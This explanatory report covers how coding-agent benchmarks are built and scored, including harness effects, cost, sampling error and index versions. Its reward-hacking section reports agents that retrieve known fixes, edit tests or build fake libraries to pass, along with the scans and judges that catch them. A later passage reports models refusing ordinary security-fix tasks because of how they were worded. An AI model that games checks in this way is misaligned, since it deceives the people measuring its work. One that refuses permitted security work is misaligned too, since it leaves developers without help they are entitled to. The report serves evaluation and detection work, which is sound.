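A patch can do what the issue asked and still be unfit for the project. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and the testing tool pytest review 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, of which the oldest was the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

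The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any refusal. METR told them to ignore missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any. In the main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that had failed SWE-bench's tests.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these, so METR divided every model's merge rate by 68%. A merge rate of 34%, for example, would become 50%. Adjusted rates were on average 24.2 points (standard error 2.7) lower than scores from the automatic tests. Before the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

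Some refusals concerned style or the project's conventions, but others were for patches that broke other code or did not fix the issue. Almost anyone would count patches with either of these last two faults as false acceptances. A patch with poor style counts as a false acceptance only if the score is supposed to measure readiness to merge.

METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one try, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after feedback, and better prompting might have prevented many rejections. The maintainers also reviewed old issues without their usual automatic checks. The study used one harness and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it gives no basis for subtracting 24 points from a late-2026 score.

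METR also checked for false rejections by having maintainers review 31 failed patches from 27 tasks. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch in only one task. This rate is far lower than OpenAI's 59.4%, but the two aren't directly comparable because OpenAI had selected tasks that o3 kept failing, which are more likely to have faulty tests, and METR's 31 patches were not a random sample.

### FrontierCode's blocking and non-blocking checks

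Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, cites METR's findings as a reason for creating FrontierCode in June 2026. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and set out what they would require before merging a solution. The checks cover much more than whether the code works.

| Quality | Check |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Hidden tests. On complex tasks, a language model first adapts them to details such as the function names that the agent chose |
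| No damage to existing features, and a clean build | Commands that must finish without an error |
| Useful tests from the agent | The agent's tests must fail on the original code |
| Limited scope | Rules about which files the agent may change and by how much |
| Readable code that suits the project | A language model judges the patch against a written criterion |

Each check is either blocking or non-blocking. A maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails a blocking check, while a non-blocking check covers something desirable. In FrontierCode 2.0, an attempt that fails any blocking check scores zero. An attempt that passes them all scores between 70% and 100%, depending on how it does on the non-blocking checks.

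One task from the original release asks the agent to write a helper function that prints warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if a developer later changed the helper to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made proper use of the helper a blocking check, so the attempt scored zero. Somebody who cares only about what the program does today would call that a false rejection.

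A FrontierCode score differs from a resolve rate because a passing attempt can earn anywhere from 70% to 100%. If four out of ten attempts fail a blocking check and the other six average 85%, the score is 6 × 85% ÷ 10 = 51%, although 60% of the attempts passed. The pass rate must lie between the score and the score divided by 0.7, so a score of 42% could mean a pass rate anywhere from 42% to 60%. Cognition publishes a separate pass rate, but some charts leave it out, including the one in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

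Each task's author tested the checks by submitting a deliberately bad solution to see if it would pass, then a valid but unusual one to see if it would fail. Cognition reports a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. As with CursorBench, the tasks are private and the benchmark's owner has its own product in the rankings.

There is good reason to grade behaviour with tests and use a judge only for the rest. In one of Rajan's experiments, a language model had to decide whether a new test would catch a particular wrong patch. Running the tests gave a conclusive result in 61 of the cases where the model had answered yes, and the model was wrong in 30 of those.

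### Reward hacking

An agent can also pass without showing the ability that the task is meant to measure, for example by editing the tests or downloading a published solution. This is called reward hacking. A downloaded solution may be correct, so better tests won't reveal the problem, and someone has to examine how the agent worked.

Current suites do this in up to three steps:

1. A rule-based scan searches the record of the run for known signs. In FrontierCode 2.0, opening the original pull request sets the score to zero outright. Weaker evidence, such as a download from a copy of the repository, sends a passing attempt to a judge.
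2. A language model reads the whole run. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 reviews every attempt that passed the tests. It sees each command and response, along with the task, its tests and the reference solution.
3. Any passing attempt that the judge flags scores zero. Artificial Analysis reports the share of all attempts that lost a pass in this way.

Other defences make the grading harder to tamper with. Some agents without network access couldn't download a software library they needed, so they made a fake one outside the patch. Dan and colleagues found that these attempts passed in the agent's own sandbox but failed in a fresh copy of the environment with the patch applied. They now test every patch in a fresh copy. Terminal-Bench 4.1 runs the agent's code under a restricted account, separately from the verifier.

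In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on and compared several ways of detecting the cheating. A language-model judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and extra hidden tests added little.

Whether an ambiguous case counts as reward hacking depends on the benchmark's definition. A developer who finds that someone has already fixed a bug would normally be right to reuse the fix. A benchmark counts this as reward hacking only because its score is supposed to show whether the agent can work out the fix. The Terminal-Bench 4.1 judge allows agents to install packages and read documentation, and it does not penalise an agent that looks for the solution, fails to find it and then solves the task. FrontierCode has different rules, so Artificial Analysis advises against comparing reward-hacking rates across the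 two suites.

Terminal-Bench also distinguishes between reward hacking by an agent and cheating by the people who submit it. An agent that reward hacks loses credit for that one attempt, while cheating gets the whole submission removed from the leaderboard. This happened to the company OpenBlock, which had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent and later apologised.

Published rates of agents retrieving a known fix vary widely. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an auditing agent read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web and sometimes from the repository's history. When Jain blocked both sources, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

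The score depended less on copying than the 63% suggests. If Opus 4.8 had needed the known fix every time it retrieved it, its score would have dropped to about 32%, but it could evidently solve most of those tasks without it. Dan and colleagues found much the same in another run, where a leading model had copied the reference solution on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them.

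The rate was much lower for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Pro V2. With the network open, it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs (5.0%) and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. On GSO, a suite in which agents make existing code run faster, Shetty and Jain (2025) found that up to 30% of a model's attempts were reward hacks that the correctness tests had missed. In Jain's runs, the model attempted reward hacks more often when instructed to keep working without stopping.

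## How the product around the model changes the score

Jain's prompt to keep working made cheating more common without any change to the model. Every coding product adds its own instructions, tools, limits and way of handling long sessions. In recent controlled comparisons, switching between popular harnesses usually changed the cost of a task more than the chance of success, though some combinations of model and harness are exceptions. Effort settings, machines and safety filters also affect scores.

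### What a harness decides at each step

A harness determines which tools the model can use. mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source harness, provides only a command line. Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, which need longer instructions. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured the starting text that each harness sends again with every step. They found 16,600 tokens (word fragments, the units in which AI companies charge for text) in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. The extra tools may not add much. Liu and Han tested Claude Opus 5 on 45 hard tasks, removing Claude Code's file-editing tools in one test and its command line in another, and in each case the number of tasks solved changed by at most one.

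The harness also decides how much of the history to keep. Because each step normally resends that history, long runs quickly become expensive. If the fixed text has P tokens and each step adds a tokens to the history, a run of n steps sends this many tokens in total:

total input = n × P + a × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Liu and Han counted 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. If each step added 1,000 tokens and neither harness shortened the history, Claude Code would send 7.1 million tokens and mini-SWE-agent would send 10.0 million, even though mini-SWE-agent's fixed text is only a twentieth as long. In the real runs, mini-SWE-agent also used the most tokens with this model. The effect on the bill depends on the discount for repeated text. One vendor charged 3% of the full price for it, and another charged 29%.

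mini-SWE-agent never shortens the history, and 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 attempts in one run ended when it no longer fitted in the context window. Most of those were on tasks that the model also failed in the other two harnesses, so the overflow probably cost it few successes.

Finally, the harness can require checks before a run ends. Dan and colleagues found that runs that included a test after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task, with the harness and run length held constant. This is a correlation, and an agent that is already failing may be less likely to reach a final test.

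### Comparisons with the same model

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, with 15 minutes per task. Qwen 3.6 Plus succeeded on 48% of tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded on 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. MiniMax's 8-point gap is a difference of only four tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 18 points.

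Vats and Golev also report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but that figure is doubtful. With Qwen, Goose's total averages about 750 tokens per turn and OpenCode's about 26,000. A harness that resends its instructions and history would normally need far more than 750, so Goose's counter probably omits most of the repeated text.

The kinds of failure differed too. Goose and OpenCode mostly failed by stopping without a solution. OpenHands-SDK did this in only 4 of 100 attempts, but it accepted a wrong solution in 14, despite having explicit verification steps. Goose and OpenCode accepted no wrong solutions. A wrong solution is harder for a developer to catch than a missing one.

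imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?* compares Claude Code, Codex and a harness called Pi on 64 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. imec, a Belgian research institute, ran two models in each harness, and every combination resolved between 28 and 33 tasks (44% to 52%). The processors were rented by the hour, so slow runs cost more. With GLM-5.3-Flash, all 64 tasks cost $22.80 in Codex and $45 in Claude Code. With Qwen3.8-27B, the same switch added only about a dollar. Pi's figures exclude runs in which an agent repeated itself until a four-hour limit, so its real bill could be higher.

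Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2. Across harnesses, GLM-5.3's scores differed by 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by 1.7, but Inkling scored 84.1% in Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode. The task explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Most scores were above 95%, which leaves little room for a harness to help.

A score can also change when the setup stays the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that single runs of one setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Liu and Han therefore compared harness changes with plain reruns, using seven models in three harnesses on the 45 hard tasks, also from Verified. The median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a change of harness and 26% for a change of model. No harness consistently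 scored highest.

| Study | Models | Harnesses | Tasks | Largest gap for one model | Largest cost difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | 2 | Goose, OpenCode, OpenHands-SDK | 50 | 8 points | About 40 times the tokens per solved task (doubtful) |
| imec | 2 | Claude Code, Codex, Pi | 64 | 8 points | Twice the processor rental |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 | mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode, Pi | 642 | 7.5 points | Twice the tokens per solved task, for Kimi K3 |
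| Liu and Han | 7 on the hard tasks, 4 on the rest | Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode | 45 hard and 445 others | 14 points on the hard tasks, 9 on the others | 4 times the price per attempt |

On the 445 other tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, one of the larger gaps. The probable cause, according to Liu and Han, is that OpenCode limits the length of a single response and does not ask the model to continue after a cut-off. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. Claude Code cut off responses in 52 attempts but prompted the model to continue. With a higher limit, OpenCode's successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

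With a different model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. A buyer can't assume that a harness's advantage with one model, or on one set of tasks, will carry over to another.

### Why some reported effects are much larger

Claude Opus 4.6's scores span almost 22 points across the Terminal-Bench leaderboard entries that Gorinova and colleagues collected. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. It also cites differences of nearly 48 points for one model on a smaller benchmark.

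Several differences could reconcile these figures with the smaller ones:

- Tight limits make the handling of history more important. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, restricted a model to a context window of 20,480 tokens, little more than Claude Code's fixed text. One version of the harness kept the full conversation. The other shortened old tool results and responded when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The second version raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.
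- A tester may connect a harness badly to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.
- Developers can train a model for a particular harness. According to Liu and Han, another study found that such models lost up to 29 points when moved elsewhere, while models without that training changed far less.
- Separate teams submit leaderboard entries, often with harnesses tuned to the benchmark. The controlled studies mostly used popular harnesses with their default settings.

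The most likely explanation is that a poor or badly connected harness can greatly lower a model's score, while the popular ones usually perform about equally well. The four controlled studies don't rule out a large gain from a specialised harness, because none of them tested the eight harnesses that beat Claude Code in Gorinova and colleagues' list.

### What a single number hides

Gorinova and colleagues argue that one end-to-end score is a poor guide to improving an agent. Their system includes code checkers, tests of the test suite and several reviewing agents. A failure doesn't show whether the model, the instructions, a tool or a reviewer caused it, so a developer has to change components one at a time and rerun everything, and a task can take hours. Gorinova and colleagues want separate tests of the components. They also want leaderboards to require entries to state the version of every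 component and include at least one comparison that changes something other than the model.

Gorinova and colleagues agree that a benchmark should measure the whole system, since that is what buyers use. They object only to using the end-to-end score alone or crediting it to the model. They compare benchmarking to software testing, where developers test individual parts as well as the assembled program.

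For someone choosing between two finished products, the reply is mostly right. It is weaker if the buyer swaps in a cheaper model or the vendor updates the harness, because the old score doesn't show what the change will do. Testing components separately would only partly solve this. OpenCode trailed with one model and led with another, so testing its components with one model might not predict their effect with another. Liu and Han's method may be more practical. They read the records of failed runs, changed one limit and reran the affected tasks.

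### Reasoning effort and spending limits

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before and between actions. Higher effort usually means more tokens and more steps. Cursor publishes CursorBench results for several settings of each model. In the mid-2026 results for version 3.1, Claude Fable 5 averaged 36 steps on its low setting and 76 on its maximum. Claude Opus 5.5 led the November 2026 results for version 4.0. The two versions have different tasks, so their scores are not comparable.

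| Effort | Fable 5, version 3.1 | Cost per task | Opus 5.5, version 4.0 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64.2% | $5.70 | 43.7% | $1.17 |
| Medium | 69.8% | $8.27 | 52.5% | $2.91 |
| High | 70.6% | $10.81 | 56.0% | $3.97 |
| Extra high | 72.0% | $13.74 | 56.0% | $6.98 |
| Maximum | 72.9% | $18.02 | 57.8% | $13.43 |

Most of the improvement comes between low and medium. If the score were a plain resolve rate, moving Fable 5 from low to medium would solve 5.6 more tasks per hundred, at about $46 for each extra success. Moving from medium to maximum would solve another 3.1, at about $315 each. That could be worth paying to fix a fault that costs a company thousands of dollars an hour, but not to fix a misaligned button.

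A small model at high effort can also beat a larger one at low effort. On version 4.0, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 48.4% at its maximum setting for $1.12 a task, while Opus 5.5 on low scored 43.7% for $1.17. A ranking that lists only each model's best score leaves out such comparisons. Agents with similar scores can also differ widely in cost, as on the leaderboard on the Kotlin programming language's website (Kotlin, 2026). In November, Codex with GPT-6 Astra resolved 70.7% of its tasks at $3.13 each, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash resolved 67.7% at $0.08.

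Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, scored 63.2% on version 3.1 at $0.55 a task. Fable 5 on low scored one point higher but cost about ten times as much. Cursor had trained Composer 2.5 for its own product, which may have raised its score. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on several independent benchmarks but first on CursorBench when every model used its default settings.

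The newer table is much less favourable to Composer, Cursor's own model. On version 4.0, Cursor listed it 73rd of 81 entries, with 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 at maximum effort was 2 points behind Composer on version 3.1 but 6.4 points ahead on version 4.0. Composer may be weaker on the longer tasks added in version 4.0, or the older tasks may have resembled those it was trained on.

A spending limit can end an attempt before the agent has finished. GPT-5, for example, scored lower on SWE-bench Pro under a $2 limit. Such a score shows what the agent can do for that amount of money, but it is weak evidence of what the agent could do with more.

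### Time limits, machines and internet access

How a benchmark grades runs that hit the time limit can matter as much as the limit itself. Dan and colleagues gave each agent 50 minutes and graded whatever patch existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 of 642 tasks, but its patches passed on 65 of them. Artificial Analysis gives zero to any attempt that exceeds the time limit. Under that rule, the same Gemini runs would have scored about 85% instead of 94.9%.

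Extra memory and processing power can also raise a score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six resource levels. At the strictest level, the system stopped any environment that exceeded the recommended amount even briefly, and 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors. With no cap, that rate fell to 0.5% and the success rate was 6 points higher.

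Giving agents up to about three times the recommended resources reduced crashes but did not clearly raise the success rate, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, agents could use approaches that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of data-science libraries, which used up the memory on a small machine before they had written any code. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed far less memory, so a small machine favours agents that use fewer resources.

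The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. Infrastructure can also change which tasks are run. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its models o3 and o4-mini because of technical problems.

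Internet access can exaggerate how much newer models have improved, because they are often better at finding published fixes. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses several programming languages, Jain found that Claude Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points at maximum effort. The lead shrank to 6.0 points when Jain removed the repository's history and blocked most of the web. Liu and Han discarded their early runs with web access because DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the known fix in 71% of attempts.

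Blocking the internet makes the test less realistic, since a developer's agent can usually read documentation online. Artificial Analysis allows internet access on FrontierCode, whereas Dan and colleagues let the agent connect only to the model.

### Safety refusals and fallback models

Some coding tasks involve finding or fixing security flaws, and a model or its provider may refuse them as dangerous. The wording of the task can be enough to cause a refusal. Ruby on Rails (2026), a project that makes software for building websites, tests models on its own tasks with three attempts each. Claude Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task written like a report from a penetration test, in which security experts try to break into a system. Its successor, Fable 5.1, fixed every problem in the same report. Gemini 3.7 Flash refused to repair a flaw that could send visitors to a malicious website,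 and Ruby on Rails blamed the wording of the bug report. The whole test has 63 attempts, so refusing one task three times lowers a model's score by 4.8 points.

Artificial Analysis treats refusals differently depending on where they come from. If the model refuses and the attempt ends, the attempt scores zero. If the provider's safety filter blocks an attempt, Artificial Analysis runs it again up to ten times and gives a zero only if every try is blocked. A filter that blocked half of all tries at random would therefore barely affect the score, although a developer would run into it often.

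Some products instead switch to another model, often a less capable one, to finish the job. Artificial Analysis scores these attempts normally, so part of a score may come from a model that isn't named in the ranking. If 2% of attempts are blocked, the index can fall by at most 2 points, but that limit doesn't cover attempts that a weaker model completed. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* lists a safety refusal rate alongside cost and running time. A company that does a lot of security work has reason to test a product with a high refusal rate on the company's own tasks, because an average over general programming tasks may include few that trigger the filter.

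## How attempts become a single number

Once the verifier has graded every attempt, the tester has to combine the grades into a score. An agent that attempts 100 tasks three times each gets 300 grades. The tester can average them, count the tasks that the agent solved at least once, or count only those it solved every time, and these methods can give very different results.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

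Suppose an agent has a fixed chance p of succeeding whenever it attempts a particular task, and its attempts don't affect each other. Three figures are in common use, each an average over all the tasks in the suite:

- pass@1 is the average of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.
- pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k is the average of p^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

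Two hypothetical agents both have a pass@1 of 60%. The steady agent always solves the same 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving each task on any attempt.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Erratic | 60% | 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% | 0.6³ = 21.6% |

pass@1 suits work where the agent gets one try and somebody checks the result, such as a bug fix that a developer reads before merging. Both agents would produce the same share of useless drafts.

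pass@3 suits work where failed attempts cost little and a reliable check can pick out a good one. Speeding up a slow function is an example, if the project already has thorough tests. In a benchmark, the hidden verifier does the picking. A developer without such a verifier may choose a wrong attempt, and would then do worse than 93.6% with the erratic agent.

pass^3 suits a job that repeats with nobody watching, such as a nightly update of a shop's software libraries. The erratic agent would get through three nights in a row only 21.6% of the time. The steady agent either can do the job or can't, and one trial would show which.

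If the shop instead picks three different jobs at random from work like the suite's, either agent has about a 21.6% chance of getting all three right. The steady agent is still easier to manage, because the shop can learn which jobs not to give it.

Testers don't know p, so they estimate the figures from repeated attempts. If c out of n attempts at a task succeeded, they consider every possible group of k attempts. Writing C(n, k) for the number of such groups, the estimates for that task are:

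pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in three of five attempts, there are ten ways to choose three of those attempts. All ten groups contain a success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. Only one group contains three successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 10%. Cubing the observed 60% success rate would give 21.6%, but this method overstates pass^3 on average.

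### Consistency across repeated runs

Real agents fall between the steady agent and the erratic one. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday office tasks, three times each. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once and 50.0% every time, with a pass@1 of 68.2%. It failed 16% of the tasks every time and had mixed results on the remaining 34%. An erratic agent with a 68.2% chance of solving each task on any attempt would have had a pass@3 of 96.8% and a pass^3 of 31.7%.

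These tasks don't test programming. Barres and colleagues also kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed at least once, which probably lowers pass^3. But coding agents show a similar pattern. In *SWE Atlas*, the source of the repository questions in the Coding Agent Index, pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores.

A stable total can hide a lot of this variation when gains on some cases offset losses on others. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of the model GLM-5.1 with the same configuration. The quality index averaged 67.28 out of 100 across the runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Yet of the 32 test cases, the model passed 15 in all five runs, failed one in all five, and got mixed results on the other 16.

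Turning down a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, doesn't remove the variation. In *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests agents on web development, two sets of first attempts by the same model, with the same settings and temperature 0, had different results on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). A second model's results changed on 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%), and its score on one project fell from 60% to 25%. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) notes that the runs studied by Bjarnason and colleagues diverged within the first few percent of their text. After that, two attempts can read different files and try different fixes.

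### Building the Coding Agent Index

Artificial Analysis calculates version 2.1 of its Coding Agent Index in four steps:

1. An agent variant attempts each of the 322 tasks three times, which makes 966 attempts. A pass earns 100% on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and the repository questions (SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA), but can earn less on FrontierCode-AA 2.0.
2. The three scores for each task become one average. Two passes and a fail give 66.7%.
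3. The task averages in each benchmark become one benchmark score, with every task counting equally.
4. The three benchmark scores become the index, with every benchmark counting equally.

The averaging in the second step makes the index a measure of the pass@1 kind. The steady and the erratic agent would tie.

The last step is to average the three benchmark scores. Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026) reports results on version 2.0 of the index for GitHub's Copilot Fusion, which chooses among Anthropic and OpenAI models for each task. It scored 51 on FrontierCode, 71 on Terminal-Bench and 57 on the repository questions, so its index score is (51 + 71 + 57) ÷ 3, or about 60. If every task had counted equally, the score would have been lower, about 58, because Copilot Fusion did best on Terminal-Bench, which has the fewest tasks.

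Equal weight for benchmarks means unequal weight for tasks. In version 2.1, moving a single task from complete failure to a perfect score has these effects:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Share of all tasks | Share of the index | Effect of one task on the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 | 41% | One third | 0.25 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | 20% | One third | 0.51 points |
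| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | 39% | One third | 0.27 points |

One Terminal-Bench task counts as much as two FrontierCode tasks, and four Terminal-Bench tasks can move the index by two points. There is a reasonable case for this weighting, since otherwise a benchmark would count for more just because it had more tasks. But one third may not be the right weight for a particular buyer, and Artificial Analysis advises people to read the index together with the separate benchmark scores.

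A benchmark also has more influence on the ranking when agents' scores on it are far apart. On 9 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra in Codex an index score of 62 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 55. Astra was 19 points ahead on Terminal-Bench and 8 points ahead on the repository questions, but 4 points behind on DeepSWE, which was then the third component. Each benchmark counts for a third of the index, so these gaps contribute 6.3, 2.7 and −1.3 points. Most of the lead came from 66 terminal tasks, and a team whose work resembled the tasks in DeepSWE would have had little reason to switch.

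### Sampling error

The 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench stand in for a much wider range of terminal work. A different 66 tasks would have produced a different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that accidental difference. For n tasks, it is:

standard error = √(variance of the task scores ÷ n)

When every score lies between 0 and 1 and the average is m, the variance is at most m × (1 − m), which peaks at 0.25 when m = 0.5. The standard error of the average of n scores is therefore at most 0.5 ÷ √n. That maximum is 6.2 percentage points for Terminal-Bench's 66 tasks, 4.5 for the 124 repository questions and 4.4 for FrontierCode's 132 tasks.

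The index is the average of three separate scores, so its standard error is at most:

√(6.2² + 4.5² + 4.4²) ÷ 3 = 2.9 points

A 95% range extends about two standard errors, or roughly 6 points, in each direction. An agent with an index of 50 could plausibly score from 44 to 56 on another set of tasks of the same kind. The calculation treats the tasks as a random sample, which they are not, so the range can't be used to predict how well an agent would do on a different kind of work.

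Small differences on one benchmark deserve even more caution. In its September results, Artificial Analysis listed two scores for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 56% in its coding index and 59% in its general index of model ability. On 66 tasks, that is a difference of about two.

Running each task more often removes only part of the error. The variance of the task scores has two sources:

variance = differences in difficulty between tasks + luck within each task ÷ attempts per task

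All the variance in the steady agent's score comes from differences between tasks, so its standard error on 66 tasks is 6.0 points whether it makes one attempt per task or a hundred. The erratic agent's variance comes entirely from luck, so its standard error falls from 6.0 points with one attempt per task to 3.5 with three and 0.6 with a hundred.

GPT-6.2 Astra had mixed results on some of the 100 office tasks, passing some attempts and failing others. Given how many tasks were mixed, the standard error of its score would be about 4.7 points with one attempt per task, 3.8 with three and 3.2 with an unlimited number. Beyond three attempts per task, adding tasks would be a better way to make the score more precise.

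Error bars based only on repeated runs can understate the uncertainty in a score. In *EvoWeb* (2026), agents had to make a series of changes to each of 32 web applications. Over three runs, Claude Fable 5's grade had a standard deviation of 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. *EvoWeb* points out that this figure leaves out the effect of choosing those 32 applications.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

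When two agents attempt the same tasks, the difference between their scores is more precise than either score alone. If the suite happens to contain unusually hard tasks, both scores fall, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that effect.

Suppose two agents attempt the same 66 tasks once each. Both solve the same 28 tasks and fail the same 26. The first agent alone solves another 10, and the second alone solves another 2. The totals are 38 and 30, or 57.6% and 45.5%, a gap of 12.1 percentage points.

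Someone who knows only the totals has to treat the scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks. The standard error of the gap is then 8.6 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With the result for each task, a reader can ignore the 54 tasks on which the agents agree and check whether chance could explain the 10 to 2 split on the other 12. The standard error of the gap falls to 5.0 points, and two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

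This method needs results for individual tasks, which many leaderboards don't publish. It also helps less when agents succeed on different tasks, and it doesn't remove the effect of luck in a single run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a setup that led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks, with an advantage of 0.300 on a single task. Nobody had repeated the run, so it was unclear whether the lead would last.

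Repeated attempts are more useful here because luck accounts for more of the remaining error. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Bjarnason and colleagues recorded 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs, while detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. Halving the difference to be detected requires four times as many runs, and 36 runs of a 500-task suite add up to 18,000 attempts.

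Scores vary by chance more in some setups than in others. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports three runs each of eight setups on subsets of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The standard deviation of pass@1 ranged from 0.87 to 4.00 points across the setups. In *EvoWeb*, Claude Opus 4.8's results varied about six times as much as Fable 5's. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, but a tester can't assume that one agent's margin of error applies to another.

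### Eight versions in seven months

Both agents also have to be on the same version of the index. Artificial Analysis has changed the tasks or the grading seven times since it released the first version:

| Version | Period in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May to June | Hard SWE-bench Pro tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and repository questions |
| 1.1 | June to July | DeepSWE replaced the SWE-bench Pro tasks |
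| 1.2 | July | An answer to a repository question had to meet every criterion, with no more partial credit |
| 1.3 | July to August | Revised pass-or-fail grading for the questions |
| 1.4 | August to September | Terminal-Bench 2.1, with zero for reward hacking |
| 1.5 | September to October | 66 harder tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, and a new judge for the questions |
| 2.0 | October to November | FrontierCode 1.1 replaced DeepSWE, and the questions got another judge and reworded criteria |
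| 2.1 | From November | FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.1 |

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5, the news site The Decoder reported that it shared first place in the index with GPT-5.6 Sol, at 67 points. By 9 September, after the move to Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5 had fallen to 60 and Sol to 55. The harder tasks are the obvious explanation for the drops, though the effort settings may have differed. Sol scored 89% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but 40% on version 4.0 in Artificial Analysis' general index.

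One agent lost 7 points and the other lost 12, which turned a tie into a five-point gap. Adding a fixed number of points to the newer scores therefore wouldn't make them comparable to the older ones.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which both scored 62 on the new version, were ahead of both former leaders on that version. But a single trend line across versions would show the top score falling from 67 at the launch of Opus 5 to 62 on 9 September, as if coding agents had become worse. To measure progress, a tester has to run old and new agents on the same version or use a scale designed to connect versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched such a scale in October, a separate Progress Index that tracks models' ability on one continuous scale.

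### Leading scores in late 2026

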